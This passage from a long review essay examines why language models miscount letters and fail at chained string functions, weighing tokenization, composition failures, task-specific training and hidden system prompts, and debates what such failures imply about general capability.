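Rahmani's blog post, also called *Debugging Code World Models*, plots a baseline of this kind and likewise finds that accuracy falls far below it.

The gap remains even without assuming that the steps fail independently. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, use the fact that a chain can fail only if at least one step fails, so its error rate can't exceed the sum of its steps' error rates, however the errors are related. For five steps with an average error rate of 4.7%, that limit is 23.5%, but CWM got 75% of the answers wrong. CWM must have failed on individual functions more often inside the chains than when it was tested on them separately.

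The 95.3% is probably too high, because Rahmani selected functions using only ten trials each. A function that CWM gets right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring nine or ten out of ten. But this overestimate affects every depth equally, so it can't explain why the implied accuracy per step falls from 0.87 to 0.76. With 100 chains at each depth, chance is unlikely to explain the drop either.

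Text length is another possible cause of part of the fall. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy declines as the text gets longer. It also found that models make more mistakes when the text already contains their earlier ones, but that has little bearing here, since one mistake in a chain normally makes the final answer wrong anyway.

### Is tokenization to blame?

Rahmani also tested chains of five functions on seven other kinds of data, including numbers, lists and sets, and CWM got every one right. Rahmani concludes that CWM can compose functions reliably and that its errors come from how tokens represent strings. For example, the characters "-." alone are a single token, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so a model that has to split the string at each "-." can't just look for a matching token. Each function in a chain also changes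 the string, and the new string may break into tokens quite differently.

Other results fit this account. In a benchmark of short Python programs, the correct output was a string for 46% of all programs but for 73% of those that CWM got wrong. CWM made no errors on chains of list functions, even though these functions included reversing a list and dropping its first item, the first two steps of the "mirror" chain. Reversing a whole string, however, was not among the 15 functions that it got right at least 90% of the time.

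CWM can also apply very long sequences of simple operations. Rahmani had it track five variables as they repeatedly swapped values. When the program supplied the correct command at each step, CWM had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps, which implies per-step accuracy above 99.9%. When it had to write out the commands itself, it often lost its place in the program and copied a command wrongly, and accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps.

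The comparison between strings and other data is limited by its small samples. There were only ten chains for each kind of data, and a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about 6% of the time. Taken together, though, the 70 correct answers out of 70 on the other data rule out an accuracy near the 25% for strings.

A bigger problem is that the functions differed in difficulty. The functions for other data included leaving a true/false value unchanged, taking the last digit of a number and adding a 0 to the end of a list. The string functions included shifting every letter along the alphabet and replacing each vowel with a particular digit. Some also made the string much longer, whereas the list functions changed the length by at most one item. For example, putting hyphens between six letters gives 11 characters, and repeating the result three times gives 33. A string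 function late in a chain could therefore receive a much longer input than in the single-function test, which would lower accuracy per step even if tokens caused no problems.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) shows that nesting depth can be a misleading measure of difficulty. A small transformer's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% as expressions became more deeply nested, but the answers also became longer. When the researchers held the input length at six and limited answer length, accuracy rose from 58% at a nesting level of three to 99% at six. Under these limits, the more deeply nested expressions mostly joined pieces together and had few functions to apply.

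Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM got wrong, giving intermediate results their own variables and expanding some string operations into loops over single characters. This raised accuracy on string chains by only three to five points, so hidden intermediate values were evidently not the main obstacle. The test is weaker evidence about the role of tokens, because the rewriting expanded only a few operations, such as searching for a single character. CWM could also use only half as many tokens for its working on string chains as on the other chains, and Rahmani doesn't say how many chains it failed to finish.

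A cleaner test would run the same functions on a string and on a list of its letters, keeping the length and operations the same and changing only the representation.

### Chaining without a tokenizer

Shin and colleagues trained a transformer with 14 million parameters and no tokenizer, so it reads and writes single characters. They trained it on 21 string functions based on those of Yuan and colleagues, covering single functions and every ordered pair but no chains of three or more. They discarded any test chain in which a function made no difference to the final answer, which prevents the problem with "strawberry".

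The model attempted longer chains in two setups. In the first, it received the whole chain and had to write each intermediate string before the answer. In the second, it received one function at a time, and software passed each output, uncorrected, to the next function as input. The table gives the model's percentage of correct final answers in each setup.

| Chain | Whole chain | One function at a time |
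|---|---|---|
| Four functions | 0.2 | 85.4 |
| Five functions | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Four functions that keep the length unchanged | 0.0 | 90.0 |

The model could do nearly all the steps, even on strings it had produced itself, but it couldn't carry out the chain unaided. When the software controlled the order, the implied accuracy per step was about 0.96 for four functions and 0.95 for five, close to the constant rate expected if errors are independent. Accuracy was higher with functions that keep the string's length unchanged, which is consistent with longer strings causing some of the errors, though those functions may also be easier in other ways.

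Tokenization can't explain this model's failure on whole chains, because every character was visible to it. But the model was tiny, and its training examples never combined more than two functions. Its failure therefore resembles that of Lake and Baroni's networks on commands longer than those in training. CWM is more than 2,000 times as large, and tokenization could still cause many of its errors.

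### Training a model on its own chained answers

Shin and colleagues then trained the model to do the whole chain, using the answers it had produced one function at a time as examples. Nobody supplied correct answers. For chains of five, 77% of the 512 examples were right. Every wrong example had a mistake in at least one step, so joining the steps added no errors.

A short period of this training raised accuracy on new chains of five from 0% to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2%. On chains of four, accuracy reached 38.7% and then 50.1%. Reinforcement learning alone did not help on chains of five, even with twice as many generated tokens, because the model never produced a correct chain and so never received a reward. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model on chains of two, which it sometimes got right from the start.

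The method depends on a valid rule for combining the parts. Letter counts can be added, but some tasks, such as finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, have no simple rule. The longest runs in 01111 and 11200 are four and two, but joining the strings gives 0111111200, which has a run of six, so a model that answered both parts correctly and took the larger number would be wrong.

Addition has the same problem when a carry crosses the boundary between two blocks of digits. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joining the results, gives 33105 instead of 3405. When Shin and colleagues trained a model on all such combined answers, its average accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits was 33.5%. Leaving out the problems with a carry across a boundary raised the average to 93.7%. The errors in the first case came from the researchers' joining rule, so better arithmetic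 by the model could not have fixed them.

### Does the model compute the value in the middle?

When a model has to answer at once, its answer doesn't show whether it worked through the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied this in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using 18 tasks that each combine two functions. One task was to find a word's opposite and translate that into Spanish, another was to name the birth year of a book's author, and a third was to add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

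They first measured what earlier researchers had called the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong even though it can do each step separately. On a sample of four tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek, with 41% for its ordinary model and 31% for its reasoning model.

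Part of the gap arises because the prompts gave only inputs and outputs, so the model had to infer the rule as well as apply it, and "add 100, then double" is harder to infer than either step alone. When Khandelwal and Pavlick stated the rule, the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly closed it.

They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. It was clearly visible in some tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, where the intermediate value is the English opposite ("authentic" between "bogus" and "auténtico"). But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name.

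The model could answer correctly with or without the intermediate step. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate value accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The arrangement of the embeddings was a better predictor of the direct route. The model tended to skip the intermediate step when adding the same fixed list of numbers to each input's embedding led close to the answer. How close it led accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate value appeared.

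The logit lens can miss information stored in another form, so finding no intermediate value doesn't prove that the model never computed one. So Khandelwal and Pavlick also transplanted activations between questions. In the tasks with opposites, inserting the activations for a different word moved the answer towards the translation of that word's opposite, so the model was evidently using the intermediate value in those tasks.

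One of the 18 tasks chained two string functions by dropping the last letter of a word and reversing the rest, so that "responsible" becomes "lbisnopser". The model succeeded too rarely for the researchers to analyse how it did so, and their results don't show whether models compute the middle value (here, "responsibl") in chains of string functions.

Writing down the intermediate result also seems to matter during training. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on nested changes to sentences without showing it the result of the first change. The model's answers were often partly right but rarely matched the correct answer exactly.

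### Errors in the parts or a failure to compose?

Accuracy on single functions is a fair baseline only if the functions receive the same inputs as they do in the chain. A better method is to take each intermediate string from a chain that the model got wrong and ask the model to apply only the next function to it. If the model gets every step right separately, the failure comes from the chaining. If it fails one of the steps again, it is weak at that function, perhaps with long or unusual strings.

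Having software pass the outputs along tests the same thing on a larger scale. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) did this with nested functions that each added 1, 2 or 3 to a number, keeping the prompt the same length at every depth. Four of the 11 open models reliably handled two or three functions in a single answer. On chains of eight, even these four did better when given one function at a time than when given two or three.

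Three OLMo 2 models failed on long chains because they were unreliable at the individual functions, so giving them one function at a time helped little. On chains of eight, their accuracy was 4% to 6% with one function at a time and 0% to 3% with the whole chain. On chains of two, it was 37% to 59% with one function at a time, which implies that each step succeeded only about 61% to 77% of the time.

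The shape of the decline is weaker evidence. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested three larger models on reversing lists and on repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it. A formula based on noise building up in the attention mechanism fitted their accuracy well, and the researchers suggest that noise explains the errors better than an inability to compose functions. But accuracy would also fall with length if the model lost its place or if the later steps were harder.

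By these standards, the Llama model that had learned only single functions failed to compose, since its written answers left functions out. Shin and colleagues' small model also failed to compose, as it went from 0% to 77.3% when software managed the chain. It is still unclear whether CWM fails in this way. Its output contains every intermediate string, so a researcher could find the first wrong one in each failed chain and give CWM that single step again, once as ordinary text and once as a list of characters.

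## What does a correct answer show?

A chatbot that now finds three r's in "strawberry" may have learned to count letters, or it may have learned only the answer to that question. The correct answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers can investigate right answers the same way they investigate wrong ones, by changing the word, the length of the string or the conditions of the test and seeing whether the answers stay right.

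### Five routes to the right answer

A model could reach the answer in at least five ways:

- It recalls the answer. The strawberry question has been famous since 2024, so newer training text probably contains both the question and the answer.
- It spells the word out and counts the letters in writing.
- It writes a program, and ordinary software runs it.
- Its developer trained it on letter counting, so it has practised many questions of exactly this kind.
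- It has a general procedure for applying a stated rule to symbols, including rules and symbols it has never practised.

The routes can overlap. For example, a model may spell words out because its developer trained it to, and a general procedure may need written steps. The table shows how accuracy should change if a model relies on only one route.

| Route | Altered or invented words | Much longer strings | Tools off | No written steps | Related task it hasn't practised |
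|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | falls | falls | holds | holds | falls |
| Spelling out and counting | holds | falls gradually | holds | falls | depends on the task |
| Running code | holds | holds until the model miscopies the string | falls | holds | holds |
| Training on the task | may fall | falls beyond the practised lengths | holds | holds if it practised answering at once | falls |
| General procedure | holds | falls gradually | holds | may fall | holds |

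Altering the spelling of a word can test whether a model is recalling its answer. "Strawbery" has two r's and "strawberrry" has four, so a model that has only memorised the famous answer will get both wrong. But a misspelling also changes the tokens, and models tend to turn unfamiliar strings back into real words. A researcher can allow for these effects by altering a less famous word, such as "gooseberry", in the same way. If accuracy falls much further for "strawberry", recall is the likely reason. A researcher can also keep the normal spelling and ask how many b's "strawberry" has, which leaves the word's tokens unchanged but makes the famous answer wrong.

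A program in a model's reply doesn't prove that any software ran it. In one method from *Code Prompting* (2023), the model writes Python code for a letter task and then works through the code itself, without a Python interpreter. Mistakes in that second stage are the model's own, as they would be if it had written its steps in English.

A model can give a right answer without following any procedure. Larni and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, correctly classified 96.5% of English strings that weren't palindromes but only 43.0% of those that were. Its overall score was about 70%, but much of that came from a bias towards answering "no". The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had a milder version of this bias, correctly classifying 100% of the non-palindromes and 68.5% of the palindromes. Letter counting has a similar weakness, because a model that tends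 to give small numbers will often be right.

### Joining the last letters of names

A correct answer can depend heavily on what the prompt supplies, as one letter task shows. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". They combined common first and last names at random, so models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

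Each prompt began with examples. One version of the prompt gave only their answers, while the other also gave the steps: the last letter of "Lady" is "y", the last letter of "Gaga" is "a", and joining them gives "ya". All the example names had two words, but the researchers also tested names of three and four words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of Google's PaLM model.

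| Parameters | Two words, answer only | Two words, with steps | Three words, with steps | Four words, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.6 | about 18 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 62 billion | 6.8 | about 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 billion | 7.6 | about 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

The largest PaLM model evidently encoded the last letters of common names, since it wrote them correctly when the examples showed it how. But it could seldom use this knowledge when it had to answer without writing out steps. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* calls this kind of knowledge "token awareness" and argues that written steps fail without it even when the reasoning is sound.

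The 99% is weaker evidence that PaLM could work out a procedure. Wei and colleagues call these "toy tasks" because the examples contain a complete solution and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), which used the same task, found the format so rigid that PaLM reproduced the intended steps in every case but one. Applying a supplied rule to new symbols is still symbolic reasoning, and the smallest model could rarely do it.

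The drop on longer names suggests that PaLM had not fully learned the rule. The square, cube and fourth roots of the largest model's scores imply an accuracy per word of 99.5% for two-word names, 98.2% for three and 89.1% for four. At 98.2% per word, the model would have got 93% of the four-word names right instead of 63%. One possible reason for the drop is that every worked example stopped after two words.

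Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps matters, using school mathematics problems and a different Google model, LaMDA. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of an equation, it did about as well as with no steps, so extra forward passes alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

The wording of the examples can decide the result. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Despite their best attempts, two of them couldn't write worked examples that got the model to do it, but with a third researcher's examples, the model solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they might have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list.

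Written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. Among 50 correct answers from LaMDA to the mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues found two that the model had reached by coincidence.

### Where models stand in late 2026

Controlled scores on letter counting, reversal and digit sums are hard to find for the strongest commercial models. The closest recent test, SyntaxBench (October 2026), covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. It has a task on string length, but none on counting how often one letter occurs, reversal or digit sums.

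With four worked examples and reasoning mode off, the Qwen3.5 models gave the correct length for 69.8% of strings at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results across four tasks: string length, detecting a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B detected letters with 99.4% accuracy, but turning reasoning on had mixed effects overall.

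A model that can find a word's length and detect its letters has much of what it needs to count letters. It may still fail to combine the two skills, as the models in *The Position Curse* failed to combine counting a list with finding an item in it. The SyntaxBench scores make it likely, but not certain, that larger open models can count letters in most ordinary words.

Some recent papers report much lower scores because they test older models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, from April 2026, reports near-chance results for Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. All three models date from 2024, although the paper describes them as relatively recent. Its results are therefore little evidence of how a late-2026 chatbot with a reasoning mode would perform.

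The evidence on commercial models is more indirect. Dai and Fan measured a median capacity of about 50 identical items, which reasoning typically did not change. This is far more than any ordinary word requires.

The closest result on reversal is that Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble finding the second-to-last letter of short lists. On digit sums, the closest is that Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at keeping long running totals. Neither result can replace a direct test of reversal or digit sums.

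### Instructions the user doesn't see

A chatbot may count correctly because its developer has told it how. Companies commonly put a system prompt, which sets out how the model should behave, before the user's first message. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included an instruction to think step by step and number each letter before answering a letter-counting question. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), a blog post, quotes this instruction and describes such lines as "hot fixes" for well-known trick questions.

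Someone who typed only "How many r's are in strawberry?" was therefore testing the model together with an instruction to spell and count. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's public archive, states that these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, which developers use to send requests to the models directly. So the same model could count correctly in the app but fail to in a benchmark run through the API.

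The instruction disappeared with Claude 4. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to count step by step, making the instruction unnecessary. Later prompts are consistent with this, as those for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 contain no advice on counting. Neither do the passages on answering questions, formatting and tools in the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, published in a newer version of Anthropic's *System Prompts*.

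However, the removal doesn't prove that Anthropic trained its models on letter counting. A better model may write out its steps without being told to. The Opus 4.7 prompt also lists code execution among the features users can turn on, so a model may get the right answer by running code. A researcher would have to use the direct service, with no system prompt and no tools, to learn which of these explains a correct reply.

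### Teaching GPT-4o to count one letter

A model trained on letter counting may learn a general skill or something much narrower. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* tests this with GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the model (adjusted its parameters to fit examples) on 7,790 English words, each paired with the number of r's in it. They then tested it on another 7,790 words, asking about a's and m's as well as r's. They also fine-tuned separate copies on a's and on m's. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

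| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the model how many r's each token contains. That would explain the improvement on r, because new words consist largely of familiar tokens. It can't explain why errors on m fell from 11.77% to 1.60%, since knowing how many r's a token contains doesn't help with counting its m's. The model must have learned something that applies to both letters. For example, it may have become better at using spellings it already knew when it has to answer immediately.

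But what it learned from r or m didn't help it count a's. A person who can count r's can count a's without further teaching, and so could a system that had learned the rule. The results don't explain why a is different. They also combine words that contain the letter with words that don't. Most English words have no m, so the model may have improved partly by no longer counting m's that aren't there. Separate error rates for words with no m, one m and two m's would show whether it did.

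The paper describes two different sets of words but reports that the original model made exactly 1,188 errors counting r's on each, so the two results may come from a single set. If the model had seen the test words during fine-tuning, it could have memorised how many r's each one has, though this wouldn't explain its improvement at counting m's.

Training a model to count one letter can evidently help it count another, but it doesn't necessarily help with other questions about the same word. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count letters, it got worse at saying how long a word is and how many different letters it contains. Asking a fine-tuned model about letters it hasn't practised is therefore only a first check. Words made of rare tokens would test whether it depends on stored letter counts for common tokens.

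### Letter tasks as exercises for reinforcement learning

Letter counting and reversal are convenient for both reinforcement learning and testing because a program can generate the questions and check the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 such programs. One generates questions about how often a letter occurs in a passage, and another generates words to spell backwards. Each has adjustable difficulty. Passages for letter counting have 5 to 15 words on the easy setting and 25 to 50 on the hard one, while words to reverse have 3 to 10 letters on the easy setting and 5 to 20 on the hard one.

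Other researchers have used these exercises. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models for 500 steps on spelling words backwards, with eight attempts at each word. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) selects 40 tasks from the library, including letter counting and reversing a sequence of words.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to spell words backward, to study how the order of training affects results. One copy started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%. The other trained on words of all lengths from the start. The first learned faster and ended with better results, even on the longest words. A small model can therefore improve at reversal with training, and its score depends partly on how its developers organised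 that training.

The library also provides evidence on transfer, which is improvement on tasks that the model hasn't practised. After training on a set of algorithmic tasks, the same Qwen model improved in other areas of the library:

| Area tested | Before training | After algorithmic training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |

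These results support transfer to algebra from practice on a mixture of procedural exercises. They don't show what letter counting or backward spelling contributes, because the example configuration that the researchers print for this kind of run includes neither. Its ten tasks include converting numbers between bases, decoding ciphers, rotating grids and applying rules to strings. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that practice on chains of string functions helped with Countdown.

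Part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The training also rewarded the model for putting its answer in the required format, and a correct answer scores nothing if the checking program can't read it. The model started at only 0.8% on geometry, so this effect could be large there. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, but in a separate experiment the model improved only from 0% to 3.3% on a game it hadn't practised. Since it learned so little about games, it may mainly have learned how to present an answer, though Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over from games to algebra. A control run that rewarded only the format would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

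Gains were generally smaller on tests from outside the library, and they depended heavily on the model. Training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry exercises raised Qwen's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised a similarly sized Llama model's score only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than the margin of error.

Freshly generated questions make it harder for a model to succeed by recalling an answer. Questions about short words must eventually repeat, because there are only 17,576 strings of three letters, although Stojanovski and colleagues say that no two questions are identical. A model can also succeed by learning a method that works only on the kind of question the generator produces.

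### How practice changes the test

Training on a task makes a correct answer weaker evidence of a general ability. Suppose a system with a general procedure answers 95% of letter-counting questions correctly, and one without it answers 20% correctly. A correct answer is then 4.75 times as likely from the first system as from the second (0.95/0.20). If developers train the second system on letter counting until it reaches 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06. A correct answer then barely helps to distinguish the two systems, even though the second has become more reliable. These figures are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever practice lets a system succeed without the general procedure.

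A skill learned through training can still be real. Children also learn to count by practising, and we accept that they can count. The important question is how far the skill extends, which researchers can test by changing the rule slightly. They could ask for the number of r's in "strawberry" that come directly after a vowel, which is one, or for the sum of the digits at even positions in 4827193, which is 8 + 7 + 9 = 24. A system with a general procedure should need only the new instruction. A system that has only practised the standard questions may answer three and 34, which are the total number of r's and the sum of all the digits.

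Failures can also be easier to interpret when a model has practiced the task. Wang and colleagues' token models still inserted letters badly after training on such exercises, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain their failures.

New variants are useful tests only while models haven't been trained on them. A developer could quickly add the vowel question to a model's training, because a few lines of code can generate endless examples. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on, so a researcher who wants to test for a general procedure has to invent rules that nobody is likely to have used and keep them private until the test is over.

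## How do people argue from these failures to general capability, and do the arguments hold?

Arguments about letter counting are usually part of a larger dispute about what language models can do. Some people take the errors as evidence that the models match patterns without understanding anything. Others blame the tokenizer and think the errors reveal nothing about intelligence. A third group thinks a model's abilities are uneven, so the tasks people find easy are a poor guide to what it can do.

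### Pattern-matching without understanding

An article on the technology site VentureBeat argues from failures at letter counting that ChatGPT and Claude are "pattern matching predictive algorithms" and can't understand or reason. The argument is intuitive because it works for people. If someone spelled "strawberry" correctly but found only two r's in it, even after a second look, we would doubt that they understood counting.

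Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has a better argument that doesn't depend on any particular word. In *GPT-5* (2025), he recalls writing in 1998 that language and reasoning are full of universals, rules that hold for every case. "Reverse the string" is such a rule, since it covers strings of any length. Marcus found that the networks of the 1990s couldn't reliably extend universals beyond their training examples, and he argues that today's models have the same weakness, which would explain both miscounted letters and illegal chess moves.

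Fixing one error doesn't answer that argument. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, Healy (2025) published a conversation in which the model miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and gave justifications for its count when challenged. A few days later, Marcus acknowledged that OpenAI had already corrected some errors of this kind, but he still expected the general weakness to remain.

Long before "strawberry", critics were collecting easy questions that models got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes a list that Marcus published in January 2020. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. The blog's author bet that larger models would overcome such errors, and models now solve much harder problems. Marcus can reply that each generation's training covers more cases, but that models still fail on cases outside it. Testing that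 reply requires specifying in advance which tasks lie outside a model's training. Otherwise a critic can wait for the result and call the task familiar only if the model succeeded, so no result could count against his claim.

Mark Liberman, a linguist who has documented these failures on Language Log, draws a more limited conclusion. In *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), he asked GPT-4o how many e's are in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT had answered the strawberry question correctly that morning. This time it listed a count for each word but left some words out and miscounted others, finding three e's in "becomes" and none in "powers", for example. It gave a total of 56, although its own counts added up to 55 and the right answer is 50. When Liberman asked again, it gave 50 and supplied working Python code.

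Liberman concluded that such systems are useful but "not generally reliable outside of cases they've been specifically trained and tested on". This claim is about reliability, and it could be true whether or not the systems understand anything.

Another version of the argument is that long proofs and programs require keeping track of symbols, so a model that loses its place in a short string should make mistakes that ruin larger work. Dai and Fan propose a cautious form of this idea, that counting tests a general ability to keep track of a task.

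### What the Riemann proof refutes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 label for models that supposedly string words together without regard to meaning, and Aaronson uses it ironically. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

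The proof refutes the idea that language models must fail at hard symbolic tasks because they fail at easy ones. A strict counterexample would be a single system that fails the easy task and succeeds at the hard one, but letter-counting scores for the model behind the proof don't seem to be public. Less capable models do provide smaller counterexamples. In Xu and Ma's tests, for instance, Phi-3 scored more than twice as high on school mathematics as on letter counting.

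We can infer that a person who can't count can't do advanced mathematics, because people learn to count long before they learn advanced mathematics, which builds on counting. A model's training doesn't follow that order. A model can also write a Lean proof using tokens it processes as whole units, so it rarely has to identify the letters in them. Letter counting is therefore not a foundation of mathematics for a model in the way that counting is for a child.

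Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but disputes what people infer from it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

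Alpöge's guidance does limit what the proof shows about AI working alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. The proof is also not an isolated success. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes ten major problems that OpenAI announced it had solved that August, including one of the most important open questions in group theory.

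Marcus also objects that the proof is inelegant and has not yet taught mathematicians any new techniques. It is hard to read. Marcus gives its length as 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, but Landymore reports that the real one is still about 60,000. Someone could therefore argue that Claude manipulated symbols correctly without understanding them. But a Lean proof consists of applying rules to symbols, so anyone who argues this has given up the original claim, which was that letter counting shows models can't apply such rules.

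The argument about foundations is stronger. Suppose a model made independent mistakes at an average rate of one per million lines, and nothing caught them. The chance of getting all 17.4 million lines right would be about one in 36 million. But the Lean proof checker rejects invalid steps, so the model can try again. If each attempt at a step independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A model that often makes mistakes can therefore produce a very long proof with none, as long as the checker is reliable.

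Most requests to a chatbot come with no such checker. Marcus notes that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult in most other fields. Someone who asks a chatbot to count letters or add up their expenses usually gets one answer, and a small mistake carries over into whatever they do next. The proof therefore doesn't justify ignoring errors on easy tasks.

### Blaming the tokenizer

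A commenter called Yuval wrote under Liberman's 2024 post that "Tokenization is the root cause of this pathology". Yuval argued that the model is completing text rather than counting, and that it makes up a number if its training hasn't taught it how many of each letter a word contains. On this view, we can learn no more about the model's reasoning from this error than we can about a colour-blind person's reasoning from their mistake about a red tie.

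The LessWrong post on pixels and characters extends the argument to images. Claude failed completely at a visual puzzle when given it as a series of screenshots, but solved it when given it as text with one token for each pixel. It could evidently work out the pattern once it had usable access to the grid.

Experiments on letters support much of this. Wang and colleagues' byte models inserted letters into words almost perfectly, while similar models with ordinary tokens mostly failed. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, the journalist Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts the explanation because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens should be familiar however a tokenizer splits it. But a model can learn how people use a token without learning which letters it contains. Fu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a word's frequency and counting errors, which suggests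 that familiarity helps little.

The tokenizer can't explain every error, however. Dai and Fan's models lost count of rows of identical letters. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed the order of whole words much less accurately when the answer was unlikely text. In Liberman's test, GPT-4o wrote out its counts as numbers but still gave a total that was one too high.

An error caused by tokenization can still reveal something about intelligence. Tokenization explains why letter counting is hard for a model, but not why the model answers without spelling the word first. GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly when it wrote out its steps. People who are bad at mental arithmetic usually know it and work on paper instead. Recognising that a question needs a slower method is part of solving problems well, and a model that gives a quick wrong answer has failed to do this.

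Liberman raised a similar point with Yuval, asking why developers don't guide the system towards a suitable method when it sometimes uses one by itself. Yuval replied that models need dedicated training to recognise when they should run code, and that letter counting was probably a low priority. If so, the errors also reflect developers' training choices, which they can change without replacing the tokenizer.

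### When is an excuse legitimate?

The tokenizer argument relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines that fail in ways people don't. Such a failure may be superficial or may reflect a deep difference in ability.

People who can count also miscount under bad conditions. Philip Taylor, another commenter on Liberman's post, admitted that he hadn't noticed the r in "straw" even after reading a comment that pointed it out, but nobody would conclude from this that he can't count. A fair comparison with a model that has to answer immediately would use people who hear the word only once and must reply right away, without writing anything down.

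In *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same knowledge. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check whether it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The second method doesn't require the model to interpret a question about grammar. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the gap was largest for small models and those trained on less data, so a weak model's low score may understate what it has learned.

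*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes people make when they treat human minds as the standard. One is to overlook obstacles that make a competent model fail. The other is to dismiss a method as not genuine because people don't use it. Suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by adding stored counts for its tokens. People don't count this way, but that alone doesn't make the method a trick. If it works for any word and any letter, the model can count letters, even if it lacks other abilities.

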